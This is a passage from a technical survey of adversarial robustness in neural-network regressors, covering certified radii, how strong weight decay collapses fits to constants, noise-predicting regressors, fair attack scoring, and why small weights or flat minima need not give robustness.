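With σ = 0.5, a standard deviation of 10 and a tolerance of 2, the radius is 0.10. This formula covers the worst case, in which all the variation lies in the direction the attacker chooses. If the smoothed function's gradient has a length of only 5, much of the variation must come from elsewhere, and the radius rises to 0.19.

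A version that also uses known limits on the output was tested on predicting the angle of a rotated handwritten digit to within 10 degrees and estimating a person's age from a photograph to within 6 years. The table gives the average certified radius across 100 images.

| Certificate | Digit rotation | Age |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, variance and output limits | 0.090 | 1.65 |
| Same, with gradient | 0.210 | 2.15 |
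| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 0.82 |

For 95% of the digit images, the prediction was within 10 degrees of the truth and the certified radius was at least 0.15. With a required radius of 0.25, the share fell to 5%.

Zhang and Frank also ran PGD to compare these radii with the size of input change an attack needs. PGD found no harmful change within its search limit for 18 of 100 digits. On the other 82, it needed a change about 3.4 times the certified radius on average. The true limit lies between the two, but on two digits PGD succeeded inside the certified radius. In practice, the guarantee holds only with high probability, because the method estimates the variance and gradient from a finite number of noisy copies and its confidence intervals are approximate.

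These radii are small compared with FGSM perturbations, which change every feature. Changing each of 784 pixels by ε gives a Euclidean change of 28ε, so a radius of 0.210 covers such changes only up to ε = 0.0075. Rekavandi and colleagues cite results showing that the ℓ∞ radius certified by smoothing generally shrinks as the number of features grows. For inputs with thousands of features, a certificate may therefore cover only the smallest values of ε on an FGSM attack curve.

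## Very large penalties and the pull toward a constant prediction

Weight decay and gradient penalties both pull a regressor towards a constant prediction, which has no slope and needs no weights apart from an output bias. A large enough λ makes the prediction constant or nearly constant. The type of penalty and the network's depth determine what the regressor loses as λ grows and whether the change is gradual.

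### Detail goes first

Suppose the target is sin(x) + 0.3 × sin(10x), a slow wave with a ripple on it. A flexible regressor minimises the average squared error plus λ times the average squared slope of its output. The average squared slope of sin(kx) is k² times the average square of sin(kx), so the best fit multiplies each wave by 1/(1 + λk²).

| λ | Slow wave kept | Ripple kept | Steepest slope | Average squared error |
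|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 4.0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 99% | 50% | 2.5 | 0.01 |
| 0.1 | 91% | 9% | 1.2 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 50% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 9% | 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.46 |

A constant prediction would have an error of 0.545. At λ = 0.1, the steepest slope has fallen by 70% and the error is only 8% of the constant's. Raising λ to 1 roughly halves the remaining slope, but the error quadruples because the penalty is now flattening the slow wave. If the ripple was noise, raising λ to 0.1 loses no real accuracy.

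Weight decay can also remove detail in sudden steps. Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner (2025), in *Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks*, trained a network with two hidden layers to classify handwritten digits. They then raised the penalty a little at a time, continuing training from the previous weights each time. The error rose in five pronounced jumps, and at each jump the network stopped recognising particular digits. The jumps occurred at the same values of λ in three networks with different initial weights.

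Ladewig, Ersoy and Wiesner (2026), in *Cascading Through the Hierarchy*, derive a similar sequence for linear networks trained on squared error. Under a condition on how the inputs are correlated, the relation between inputs and outputs splits into independent patterns, each with a strength η. If the inputs are also uncorrelated with a variance of 1, a network with one hidden layer and a penalty of λ reduces each strength to max(η − λ, 0). A penalty of 0.4 therefore reduces strengths of 0.95, 0.55 and 0.3 to 0.55, 0.15 and 0. Ridge regression with the same penalty would keep 71% of each. A linear network with a single output has only one such pattern, so it goes straight from a weakened fit to a constant as the penalty grows.

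### Depth can make the change abrupt

The simplest network that shows the effect of depth is a chain of L weights without ReLU or biases. It multiplies the input by the product of its weights, p. If the true slope is y and the inputs have a mean square of 1, training minimises

½(y − p)² + (λ/2) × (sum of squared weights)

The data error has a factor of ½ here, so a given λ corresponds to 2λ in the weight decay objective above. For a given positive p, the sum of squared weights is smallest when every weight has the same size, p^(1/L). The penalty is then (λL/2) × p^(2/L).

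With one weight, this is ridge regression and p = y/(1 + λ), which never reaches zero. With two weights, the penalty is λp, which grows by the same amount for each unit of slope, so the solution is p = max(y − λ, 0).

With three weights, the penalty is (3λ/2) × p^(2/3), which rises most steeply near zero, so a small non-zero slope p is never optimal. Setting the derivative to zero gives (y − p) × p^(1/3) = λ for any non-zero solution. This solution has the same objective value as p = 0 when p = y/2, which happens at λ = (y/2)^(4/3). The best slope is at least y/2 for λ up to this value and zero for larger λ. The table gives the best p for y = 1.

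| λ | One weight | Two weights | Three weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| 0.3 | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| 0.39 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.51 |
| 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |

FGSM shifts the prediction by εp. Between λ = 0.39 and λ = 0.40, the damage to the three-weight chain therefore falls from about half that of an exact fit to zero, while the clean risk rises from 0.24 to 1. Judged only by the attack's effect, this small increase in λ would look like a sudden, complete success.

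Longer chains collapse at a smaller λ and from a steeper slope. The best slope just before the collapse is y × (L − 2)/(L − 1). With ten weights and y = 1, that slope is 0.89, and the collapse comes at λ ≈ 0.10. Weight decay can then flatten the function by at most 11% before the collapse, so no value of λ makes a moderately flat function the best solution. A real network has more freedom than a chain because it can drop some features or bends and keep others.

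Gradient descent may not find the best solution. With three or more weights, zero is a local minimum for every positive λ, and in the three-weight chain with y = 1, a non-zero minimum also exists until λ reaches about 0.47. At λ = 0.3, a chain whose weights all start at 0.30 shrinks to zero, but one whose weights all start at 0.32 grows until its slope is 0.65. If one raises λ gradually, continuing from the previous weights each time, the weights fall to zero only when λ reaches about 0.47, and they stay at zero when one lowers λ again.

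### From the chain to real networks

Ziyin, Li and Meng (2022), in *Exact Solutions of a Deep Linear Network*, proved results of this kind for linear networks of any width with one output and random noise in the hidden units. With one hidden layer, the best solution has all weights equal to zero if and only if λ is at least the length of the vector E[xy], the average of input times target. In the chain, that length is y. With two or more hidden layers, zero is always a local minimum, and width, depth and noise affect whether a better solution exists. The signal needed for a better solution grows exponentially with depth, so they recommend reducing weight decay as networks get deeper or wider.

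They also found the effect in nonlinear networks. As they increased weight decay, the performance of the image classifier ResNet18 fell to that of a model that had learned nothing, whereas a linear model's never did. When the signal was weak, networks with two hidden layers and standard starting weights stayed at zero on tasks where linear regression still learned something.

In *Exact Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2022), Ziyin and Ueda trained linear networks of different depths. Linear regression showed no transition. With one hidden layer, the weights declined gradually to zero at a λ of about 0.45, close to the predicted value. With two hidden layers, they jumped to zero at about 0.15. Ziyin and Ueda suggest penalising the length of the weight vector raised to the number of hidden layers plus two, instead of its square. In the three-weight chain, this penalty grows like p^(4/3).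 Near zero, a small slope then improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty, so the chain keeps some slope at every λ.

Ladewig and colleagues give exact formulas for both thresholds. For three layers, the formulas give the chain's values of 0.40 and 0.47. They also trained networks with two hidden layers that used tanh, a smooth S-shaped function, instead of linear units. These networks jumped at similar values of λ. The test favoured the theory because a linear function was the best possible fit to the data. Small weights make a tanh network nearly linear, so the theory should work best close to the collapse. In a digit classifier, the theory no longer described the network once λ fell below about 0.02.

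### Regressors that also predict their own noise

Some regressors predict a mean μ and a noise level σ for each input, so that users know which predictions to trust. The usual loss for one example is

½ × [(y − μ)²/σ² + log σ²]

A large σ reduces how much errors in the mean add to the loss, but the logarithmic term grows with σ. *Understanding Pathologies of Deep Heteroskedastic Regression* (Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues, 2023) reports that a very small penalty can be enough to flatten the mean in these regressors. The noise network then fits the variation that the flat mean misses as random noise.

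Under squared error, the gradient pulls the prediction toward a target 2 away 20 times as hard as toward one 0.1 away. With a noise network, the pull is the residual divided by σ². If σ has adapted to match each residual, the pulls are 2/4 = 0.5 and 0.1/0.01 = 10. The targets close to a flat line therefore hold it in place, while those far from it barely pull on it. *Cooperative Variance Estimation and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) also describes how, when the predicted variance becomes very large, its own gradient vanishes, so training struggles to bring it back down.

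The opposite failure is just as easy to produce. If the mean fits one target exactly, σ can shrink towards zero there and the loss falls without limit. Wong-Toi and colleagues therefore penalise both networks. They control the weight of the data relative to the total penalty and the mean network's share of that penalty, and they distinguish five outcomes.

| Penalties | Mean | Predicted noise |
|---|---|---|
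| Both very strong | Constant | Constant |
| Strong, mostly on the mean | Flat | Follows the general size of the residuals |
| Weaker, almost all on the mean | Smooth or flat | Matches every single residual |
| Very weak, or almost none on the mean | Fits every target | Close to zero |
| Intermediate and balanced | Follows the trend | Follows the real noise |

Wong-Toi and colleagues trained networks with three hidden layers on data from simulated functions and four UCI data sets. For each data set, they used 22 settings of each control and repeated the training six times. The layout of outcomes was much the same across data sets, often with sharp boundaries, but the boundaries lay at different penalty strengths. The layout also appeared when they replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised their squared gradients, so it does not depend on one architecture.

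They propose searching for the useful region along a single line through the grid, on which the weight of the data rises as the mean network's share of the penalty falls. On a concrete strength data set, the model they chose this way had a mean squared error of 0.11, compared with 0.55 for an alternative called β-NLL. On the Boston housing data, its error was 1.22, compared with 0.32 for β-NLL. They had scaled the targets to a variance of 1, so always predicting the mean would give an error of about 1, and the chosen housing model did worse than that. They also warn against choosing a model by a popular calibration score, which measures whether the predicted noise is right on average, because the models with the best scores had often ignored the data.

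β-NLL multiplies each example's loss by a power of σ, treated as a fixed number. At the usual setting, the pull on the mean becomes the residual divided by σ, so in the example above both targets pull equally hard. Other methods train the mean first, or rescale its gradient to match that of squared error. Later work by the same group, *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* (2025), proves that the objective has no minimum unless the penalty covers both the mean and the noise. It also reports large differences between repeated runs. Another remedy rewrites the loss in terms of different parameters. In a test in *Amplitude Uncertainties Everywhere All at Once* (2025), it made results vary less but gave the least accurate predictions on data without noise.

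Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, avoid the competition by training the mean alone, freezing it, and then fitting the noise on held-out data. Their experiments also suggest that joint training doesn't have to end in a flat mean. Many older methods did well if training continued until the mean had converged and the scale of the noise was then corrected using held-out data. On one property of small molecules, ordinary joint training had a mean absolute error of 0.044, compared with 0.077 for a network that learned the mean with a single shared noise level. On another property, joint training had the higher error, 5.89 compared with 5.64.

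These papers did not attack their models, but a flat mean would give a level attack curve because FGSM can't shift it. The predicted noise may still follow every residual in the training data, and then a small input change can shift it a long way. An evaluation of such a regressor should therefore attack both the mean and the noise.

### What a level attack curve is worth

A model that always predicts the same value has a flat attack curve, however large its error. Any score based only on the increase in error, absolute or relative, therefore ranks such a model first, even if its predictions are wrong by a factor of ten.

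Scoring attacked predictions against the original target makes the problem worse when the attack changes the true answer. In the earlier example of y = 3x, a perfect model receives an error for responding correctly, while a constant prediction receives no extra error.

With many features, this can change the ranking by total error, though with one feature it seldom does because the constant's error before the attack is so much larger. Suppose the target is the sum of 100 independent standard normal features, each multiplied by 0.1, so that its variance is 1. FGSM at ε = 0.1 shifts the perfect model's prediction by 0.1 × 100 × 0.1 = 1, which gives it a squared error of 1, the same as the best constant. At ε = 0.2 the perfect model's error rises to 4, while the constant's stays at 1. Above about ε = 0.08, a model with all its slopes slightly too small has a lower error under attack than the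 perfect model.

The simplest way to score more fairly is to allow only input changes that don't change the true target value, as Donhauser and colleagues did by moving inputs at right angles to the true weights. In practice, an evaluator can change only features known to be irrelevant, or alter a sensor's reading while the quantity it measures stays the same.

Where the truth does change, the evaluator can set a threshold and count only the part of the shift beyond it. Expert knowledge might supply the threshold, or neighbouring training examples, as in Nguyen and Raff's penalty. If a simulator or a known formula can give the correct answer at the attacked input, the evaluator can use that as the target. The attack then has to look for the largest gap between prediction and truth, so FGSM should use the gradient of the squared gap, including the effect of the input on the truth. For a true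 slope of 3 and ε = 0.1, the largest errors that an attack can add are:

| Model | Original target | Only shifts beyond 0.3 | Correct target at the new input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Slope 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Slope 3 (the truth) | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Slope 10 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The threshold keeps the perfect model from being marked down, but it can't detect a model that responds too little to changes in the input. Only the last column ranks the perfect model above the constant prediction. That column requires knowledge that people rarely have about real data, which is why simulated data are useful here.

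### Responding too little

Research on classifiers calls this failure excessive invariance. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues showed they could change the class-specific content of almost any image in two standard data sets without changing a network's hidden activations. They attribute this partly to cross-entropy, the standard loss for classifiers. In *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019), Jacobsen looked for input changes within the usual attack limits that alter the true label but not the prediction. Classifiers trained to resist ordinary attacks were more vulnerable to these changes than classifiers without that training.

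It is unclear how far this carries over to regressors. Squared error gives some protection, because a regressor that ignores an important feature makes larger errors on ordinary data, but the protection is weak for features that vary little during training. Suppose a feature has a true weight of 3 and a variance of 0.01, is uncorrelated with the others, and ridge regression with λ = 0.1 keeps 9% of its weight. This adds only about 0.07 to the clean risk, which is easy to miss if the target has a variance of 10. If the feature later changes by 0.1, one standard deviation, the true output changes by 0.3 but the prediction changes by only about 0.03. An ordinary attack curve would show this smaller response as an improvement.

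Evaluators can test for the problem by changing a feature whose effect they know and checking whether the prediction changes by the right amount. The test doesn't require gradients, and a model that always predicts the same value will fail it.

### Choosing λ

The penalty λ has to be chosen using both clean and attacked error, measured on held-out data. Choosing by clean error alone tends to give too small a penalty for a regressor under attack, and choosing only by how much the attack increases the error gives a constant prediction. The attack should be as strong as one expects in practice and change only features that a real attacker could reach. The best constant prediction is the average of the targets, and its mean squared error is their variance. If the clean error is close to that variance, the penalty has removed nearly everything the regressor learned. If the attacked error exceeds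 it, predicting the average would have been better under attack.

How to weigh the two errors depends on how often attacks happen. If a share q of inputs comes under attack, the expected error is

(1 − q) × (clean error) + q × (attacked error)

In the earlier ridge example, least squares had a clean error of 0.25 and an error of 1.30 under FGSM at ε = 0.1. A penalty of λ = 0.25 changed these to 0.32 and 1.14, so it lowers the average error only if attackers alter more than about 30% of inputs. At ε = 0.3, that threshold drops to about 4%, but λ = 1 gives a lower average error than λ = 0.25 only when attackers alter at least about half of all inputs. Someone who can't estimate this share, q, could instead set the highest clean error they can accept and, among the values of λ that stay within it, choose the one with the lowest error under attack.

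Deep networks need a finer search over λ than ridge regression does, because the fit may collapse abruptly between one value and the next, even if two smaller values both worked. Near such a collapse, runs with different starting weights can reach different solutions, so their average may not describe any of them. It is better to report each run separately and check the training error, since a collapsed network fits its training data no better than a constant does.

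## When small weights or flat minima do not give robustness

Choosing λ well helps only if a larger λ makes the function less steep. In some networks, the weights can shrink without changing the function at all. In others, the solution with the smallest weights is more sensitive to small input changes than another that fits the data equally well. Looking for flat minima instead has similar problems.

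### Normalisation layers cancel the size of the weights

Many deep networks contain normalisation layers. The best-known kind, batch normalisation, takes the output of a hidden unit, subtracts its mean m over a batch of examples and divides by its standard deviation s. If the unit computes w·x, multiplying its weights by a positive number c also multiplies m and s by c, so

(c(w·x) − cm)/(cs) = (w·x − m)/s

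The function is the same for every c, and so are its slope and its attack curve. Weight decay could shrink these weights to a tenth of their size without making the regressor any more robust. (Real layers add a tiny constant to the variance, which matters only when the weights are extremely small.)

The size of the weights does affect training. Multiplying w by c divides the gradient with respect to w by c, so a step with learning rate η changes the direction of w by an amount proportional to η/‖w‖². Halving the weights therefore has the same effect as quadrupling the learning rate. Weight decay doesn't shrink the weights forever, because the gradient is at right angles to w, so each gradient step lengthens w slightly. Once this growth balances the decay, each step turns w by about √(2ηλ) radians, which is 0.01 for η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005. Saether and colleagues cite earlier work that found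 such a steady state. In these layers, λ mainly sets how fast the weights change direction.

Weight decay can still make a normalised network more robust in other ways. It removes the random starting weights in directions in which the data do not vary, while gradient steps restore the length of the remaining weights. The scale of the output also depends on a regressor's last layer, which usually has no normalisation after it, and on the learned number by which most normalisation layers multiply each unit's output. Decay on these parameters reduces the slope but also shrinks the predictions.

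Normalisation can even make a function steeper. After training, the network uses a fixed value of s, so the unit's slope is w/s. If the training inputs have a standard deviation of only 0.01 along the direction of w, s is 0.01 × ‖w‖ and the slope is 100, whatever the size of w. Without normalisation, a slope of 100 would require large weights, which weight decay would discourage.

### Moving scale between layers

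A ReLU network without normalisation computes the same function if one layer's weights double and the next layer's halve. Liu, Cui and Chan (2020), in *Improve Generalization and Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that this makes weight decay ineffective in deep networks. Let P be the product of the layers' norms, where a layer's norm is the square root of its sum of squared weights. P is an upper bound on the slope. After the best possible rebalancing, the sum of squared weights in a network with n layers is

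n × P^(2/n)

Doubling P multiplies this by 4^(1/n), which is 2 for two layers but only 1.15 for ten. Liu and colleagues conclude that the penalty for extra complexity disappears as networks get deeper.

This is only partly right, because the penalty also grows with n. Doubling P from 1 to 2 adds 2 to the sum in a two-layer network and 1.5 in a ten-layer one, a similar amount. Doubling P from 100 to 200 adds 200 with two layers but only 3.7 with ten. Weight decay therefore still discourages steepness in a deep network, but it penalises a very steep function only slightly more than a steep one.

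Liu and colleagues propose penalising P² directly. They also penalise the sum of absolute weights, computed after scaling every layer to a norm of 1. Moving scale between layers changes neither term. For very deep networks, P² would be extremely large at the start of training, so they penalise its logarithm instead. Each doubling of P then adds the same amount to the penalty, however large P already is.

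They compared this penalty with weight decay on image classifiers. The table gives accuracy under attack after ordinary training.

| Network and data | Attack | Weight decay | New penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers, digits | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 88.1% | 90.2% |
| Two hidden layers, digits | PGD, ε = 0.03 | 87.7% | 90.1% |
| 28 layers, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.01 | 47.2% | 50.3% |
| 28 layers, CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 0.01 | 21.3% | 16.7% |
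| 28 layers, CIFAR-10 | FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 20.0% | 28.5% |
| 28 layers, CIFAR-10 | PGD, ε = 0.03 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

The small network improved under both attacks. The deep one improved by 8.5 percentage points under FGSM at ε = 0.03, but under PGD it gained only one point at the same ε and lost more than four at ε = 0.01. Most of its apparent gain came from using a weak attack. A variant that also changed how the network combines its shortcut connections reached 30.9% accuracy under PGD at ε = 0.01, but its clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 89.1%.

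### The smallest weights that fit can be fragile

Even when the layers are perfectly balanced, the fit with the smallest weights may not be the most robust. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) gives a simple case with 10,000 features and 10,000 training examples. In each example, a different feature equals 100 and all the others are zero. Half of the targets are +1 and half are −1.

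One network that fits these data has a hidden unit for each example, with a bias that keeps the unit off until its feature exceeds 50. Another has the same units, but with the inner weights halved and the biases removed. A third, which extends their example, merges all the units for positive targets into one and all those for negative targets into another. All three predict every target exactly.

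| Network | Sum of squared weights | ℓ2 change that moves a prediction from 1 to 0 |
|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with biases | 400 | 50 |
| One unit per example, no biases | 200 | 1.4 |
| One unit per group | 2.8 | 1.0 |

These sums leave out the biases and assume that each unit's inner and outer weights are balanced. Including the biases would raise the first sum to about 20,000, but the most robust network has the largest weights either way.

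In that network, a small input change can affect only one unit, because the biases keep all the others off. The merged units respond to every feature, with a weight of 0.01 on each. Changing all 10,000 features by 0.01 can move the prediction from 1 to 0 because of the mismatch between the ℓ1 and ℓ2 norms, but the merged network is also 50 times more fragile than the first under ℓ2 attacks.

Vardi and colleagues prove a general version for classifiers with one hidden layer of ReLU units. They assume m training inputs with d features each. Every input has length √d and is nearly at right angles to the others. If the inputs are exactly at right angles, m can be at most about d/3, and otherwise it must be smaller. Each class must make up a fixed share of the data. Training uses the logistic or exponential loss, with no penalty and infinitely small steps.

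Under these losses, the weights keep growing after every label is correct, but their direction settles. Earlier work had shown that this direction satisfies the first-order conditions for the problem of finding the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. Vardi and colleagues show that for every network satisfying these conditions, a single input change with a length of order √(d/m), added for one class and subtracted for the other, flips the label of every training example. If the inputs are at right angles to each other, a network with only m hidden units could withstand changes of length up to about √d/4. If m is proportional to d, a change of constant length is enough to flip the trained network's labels, while the robust network tolerates larger changes as d increases.

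This theorem covers only training inputs and small data sets. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extends it to new inputs drawn from k clusters whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles. With at least about k(ln d)² training examples, the trained network classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But a single change of order √(d/k) flips most of those labels, while a network with one unit per cluster could withstand changes of up to √d/8. The trained network has this weakness whatever its width or starting weights, as long as training reaches a low loss.

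The theorem's conditions on the data are strict. If the clusters are as spread out as it allows, even two clusters require more than a million features. With 784 features and centres exactly at right angles to each other, the conditions allow up to 78 clusters if the clusters have almost no spread, but only two if inputs typically lie at a distance of 1 from their centre. The experiments in the 2022 paper suggest that the effect extends beyond these conditions. With up to 1,000 features and far more examples than the theorem allows, at least 92% of the training examples had nearly the lowest score in the data set, and a single change much shorter than √d flipped the labels of all of these. The length needed was almost the same at widths from 100 to 8,000.

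### What carries over to regression

The theorems don't apply directly to regressors. Under squared error, unpenalised training stops once the fit is exact, and which exact fit it reaches depends on the starting weights. Earlier work showed that training reaches the smallest-weight fit when the inputs are exactly at right angles to each other, but most data don't meet this condition. *How Does the ReLU Activation Affect the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent* (2026) works out how the two fits are related for networks with one or two units and inputs nearly at right angles.

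The example with three networks carries over to regression because all three fit the data exactly under squared error. A tiny amount of weight decay would favour the merged network over the robust one. Whether that is a mistake depends on the true function. If the target is a weighted sum of thousands of features, a good regressor should respond to all of them. We can't tell whether it is from the example's training data, because no input has more than one feature switched on.

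### A different activation can change the outcome

Small weights don't always lead to merged units. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) study K clusters whose centres have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. They argue that with ReLU, each hidden unit turns towards the average of all the cluster centres in one class, and that an attack only slightly longer than 1/√K can flip the label. *Feature Averaging* (2024) also finds that gradient descent learns such averages on similar data.

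Min and Vidal replace ReLU with a version that raises a unit's output to the power p and divides it by the length of the unit's weight vector to the power p − 1. The unit then responds much more weakly to inputs that point in a different direction from its weights. During training, the examples closest in direction to the weights change them most, so the weights align with one cluster instead of the class average. When p is at least 2, the classifier built from these individual clusters withstands attacks of size almost 0.71 for any number of clusters.

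They tested this with ten clusters, 1,000 features and 2,000 hidden units, starting from tiny weights. ReLU units learned only the two class averages, while units with p = 3 learned all ten centres. On a task of telling odd digits from even ones, robustness to a strong version of PGD also increased with p, although the units no longer matched individual digits.

The 2024 paper only conjectured that training finds these solutions. Min and Vidal (2025), in *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, proved that it does for p above 2, compact clusters and small starting weights. They also proved that no accurate classifier can withstand input changes larger than about 0.71, half the distance between two clusters. In their experiments with 20 clusters, a deeper ReLU network, a tanh network and a linear classifier all remained fragile.

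The 2025 proof uses squared error on targets of +1 and −1 but counts only changes that flip the prediction's sign, so regressors may not benefit equally. With the new activation at p = 3, the slope at a cluster centre is 3 for any number of clusters K, whereas the ReLU network's steepest slope there is √K. With ten clusters, an ℓ2 input change of 0.1 can shift the prediction by 0.33 with p = 3 and by 0.32 with ReLU. With 100 clusters, the shift is still 0.33 with p = 3 but grows to 1.0 with ReLU. For a regressor under small attacks, the new activation therefore helps only when there are many clusters.

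Training can also be too slow to reach a robust solution. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, trained a two-unit ReLU classifier on two points, −1 and +1, using the exponential loss. The most robust threshold is 0, midway between them. Gradient descent approaches this threshold, but the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln(t) after t steps. In about 10% of the runs that learned to classify both points, getting within 0.01 of the optimum would take roughly 10⁴³ steps, even at a learning rate of 1.

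The exponential loss causes this slowness because its gradient shrinks as the fit improves. Weight decay doesn't weaken this way and takes only about 1/(ηλ) steps, as in the earlier example of unused features.

### Why a flat minimum can imply a gentle slope

Some researchers hope that flat minima in weight space also make a network less sensitive to changes in its input. Ma and Ying (2021) give a reason in *On Linear Stability of SGD and Input-Smoothness of Neural Networks*. A network's first layer multiplies the input x by a matrix W. Small changes to W and to x both affect the prediction only through the product Wx, so a network that is insensitive to one should be fairly insensitive to the other.

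To make this precise, let h be the vector of rates at which the prediction changes with each entry of Wx. The gradient with respect to W has length ‖h‖ × ‖x‖, and the input gradient is Wᵀh, whose length is at most ‖W‖ × ‖h‖, where ‖W‖ is the spectral norm. Therefore

length of input gradient ≤ (‖W‖/‖x‖) × (length of gradient with respect to W)

For a regressor that fits its training data exactly under squared error, the loss's curvature, summed over all weight directions, is twice the average squared length of the prediction's gradient with respect to the weights. A flat minimum therefore keeps this gradient small on average, which limits the prediction's slope with respect to the input if the first-layer weight matrix W is small and the inputs are not too short. For example, if the total curvature is 50, the average squared length of the weight gradient is 25. If ‖W‖ is 2 and every input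 has length 10, the average squared slope at the training inputs is then at most 25 × 4/100 = 1.

D'Angelo and colleagues reported that more weight decay reduced a network's sensitivity to its weights. By the inequality, this also tightens the limit on the input gradient if ‖W‖ does not grow, but only at the training inputs.

### How rescaling breaks the link

A sharp minimum does not always mean a steep function. In the toy model f(x) = a × b × x, changing the weights to 10 and 0.1 raised the curvature from 4 to about 200 but left the slope the same. Zheng, Zhang and Mao (2020) mention the same objection to measures of flatness in *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation*.

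Rescaling the weights can also make a minimum look flatter without changing the function. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021), in *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, rescaled an image classifier with normalisation layers. Doubling its weights reduced the largest curvature from 1,990 to 505, and halving them raised it to 7,936, but the classifier's robustness stayed the same. The normalisation formula predicts this factor of four, because any given change to the weights becomes half or twice as large relative to them. The inequality above still holds in such cases, since doubling W doubles ‖W‖ and halves the gradient with respect to W, but curvature alone gives no information about the slope.

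Stutz and colleagues avoid the problem by changing each layer's weights in proportion to the norm of those weights. They then attack the network again with PGD and measure how much its loss under attack has increased. On CIFAR-10, classifiers with flatter loss by this measure tended to be more robust on new images. This held across many kinds of adversarial training and regularisation, including weight decay.

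Training methods that deliberately look for flat minima also did well. Zheng and colleagues' method, for example, minimises the worst loss that any small change to the weights can cause. Stutz and colleagues tested Entropy-SGD and adversarial weight perturbation, which changes the weights and the inputs together. Both methods improved robustness when combined with adversarial training.

These experiments don't show that flatness alone makes a network robust, because the classifiers had all trained on attacked images. The flat minima may simply have helped the robustness from that training carry over to new images. Stutz and colleagues also say that flatness of the ordinary loss can't be expected to track robustness, and most flatness-seeking methods use the ordinary loss.

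### Small weights and flat minima can conflict

Gradient descent with learning rate η can settle only where the sharpness, meaning the largest curvature of the loss, is below 2/η, so a larger learning rate rules out sharper solutions. Matveev, Fojtik and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicting Biases at the Edge of Stability*, trained networks at a wide range of learning rates and compared the final weights. Below a critical rate, weight size and sharpness hardly changed. Above it, raising the learning rate reduced sharpness but made the weights larger. This happened with both squared error and cross-entropy, and in several architectures. Test error was often lowest at an intermediate learning rate, and never where the weights were smallest.

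The paper did not test attacks on its networks, but the simple regression model it analyses can illustrate how such a conflict affects them. In this model, the slope for feature i is wᵢ². Suppose the model's single training example has features of 2 and 0.1 and a target of 2. The model can fit this example exactly using only the large feature, with a slope of 1, or only the small feature, with a slope of 20.

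| Exact fit | Sum of squared weights | Largest curvature | Shift under an ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large feature only | 1 | 32 | 0.1 |
| Small feature only | 20 | 1.6 | 2.0 |

The fit at the flatter minimum is the steeper function of the input. With a step size of η = 0.1, gradient descent can't settle on the first fit, because the curvature of the loss there exceeds 20. Any exact fit where the curvature is at most 20 has a slope of at least 7.9 for the small feature, so the same attack can shift its prediction by at least 0.85.

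Ma and Ying assume that every first-layer unit has a separate weight for every feature, so their argument doesn't rule this out. Here, each weight affects only one feature. If that feature is small in the training data, the loss is insensitive to the weight, even though an attacker can change the feature as much as any other. Putting the features on the same scale would remove the conflict in this example.

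The conflict does not always occur. Weight decay lowered the curvature in Saether and colleagues' fully connected networks, but in their convolutional networks it mainly damped the curvature's oscillations around its usual limit.

### A low average slope can hide steep regions

Regularisation can flatten most of a function and leave a few places steep, especially where the target changes abruptly. Suppose one regressor has a slope of 1 everywhere, and another has a slope of 0.5 for 99% of inputs and 50 for the remaining 1%. Their average slopes are almost identical, and so are their average shifts under an attack with ε = 0.1. But the largest shift is 0.1 for the first regressor and 5 for the second.

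Squared error gives more weight to the worst inputs. If both regressors were exact before the attack and their slopes stay constant over the range of changes the attacker can make, their RMSEs under attack are 0.1 and 0.5. But a test set of 100 inputs has a 37% chance of containing none where the second regressor's slope is steep, and both measures would then make that regressor look more robust.

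An input can also be close to a steep region without being in it. Suppose inputs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the prediction rises by 1 across an interval 0.002 wide. That interval contains 0.2% of inputs, but an attacker with ε = 0.05 can push about 10% of inputs across it. If the function is exactly flat on both sides, FGSM would miss the jump, as it missed the earlier spikes at the training points.

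The second network in the example from Vardi and colleagues has the same problem in many dimensions. At each training input, the slope is 0.01 and only one of the 10,000 units is on, but all the others are exactly at the point where they switch on. A small step in the right direction switches on 5,000 of them, and the slope along that step is 0.71. Measuring slopes at the training inputs would therefore underestimate the network's sensitivity about 70-fold, although adding a little random noise to the inputs would reveal it.

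The average distance to the threshold can miss differences in robustness, even in the two-point problem of Smorodinsky and colleagues. If the threshold is at 0.9, an attacker needs a change of 0.1 to flip one point and 1.9 to flip the other. The average is 1, the same as with the best threshold, where both distances are 1. But the smaller distance is 0.1 instead of 1, which shows that one point is nearly unprotected.

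A model's largest gradients can also be a misleading guide to its robustness. Liu and colleagues compared the lengths of the loss gradient at 10,000 test images. Parseval training, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, suppressed the largest gradients well, but this did not always make the classifier more robust. Accuracy counts each misclassified image once, however steep the function is there, so a few extreme gradients barely affect it. A regressor's mean squared error, however, can depend mostly on the few inputs with extreme gradients.

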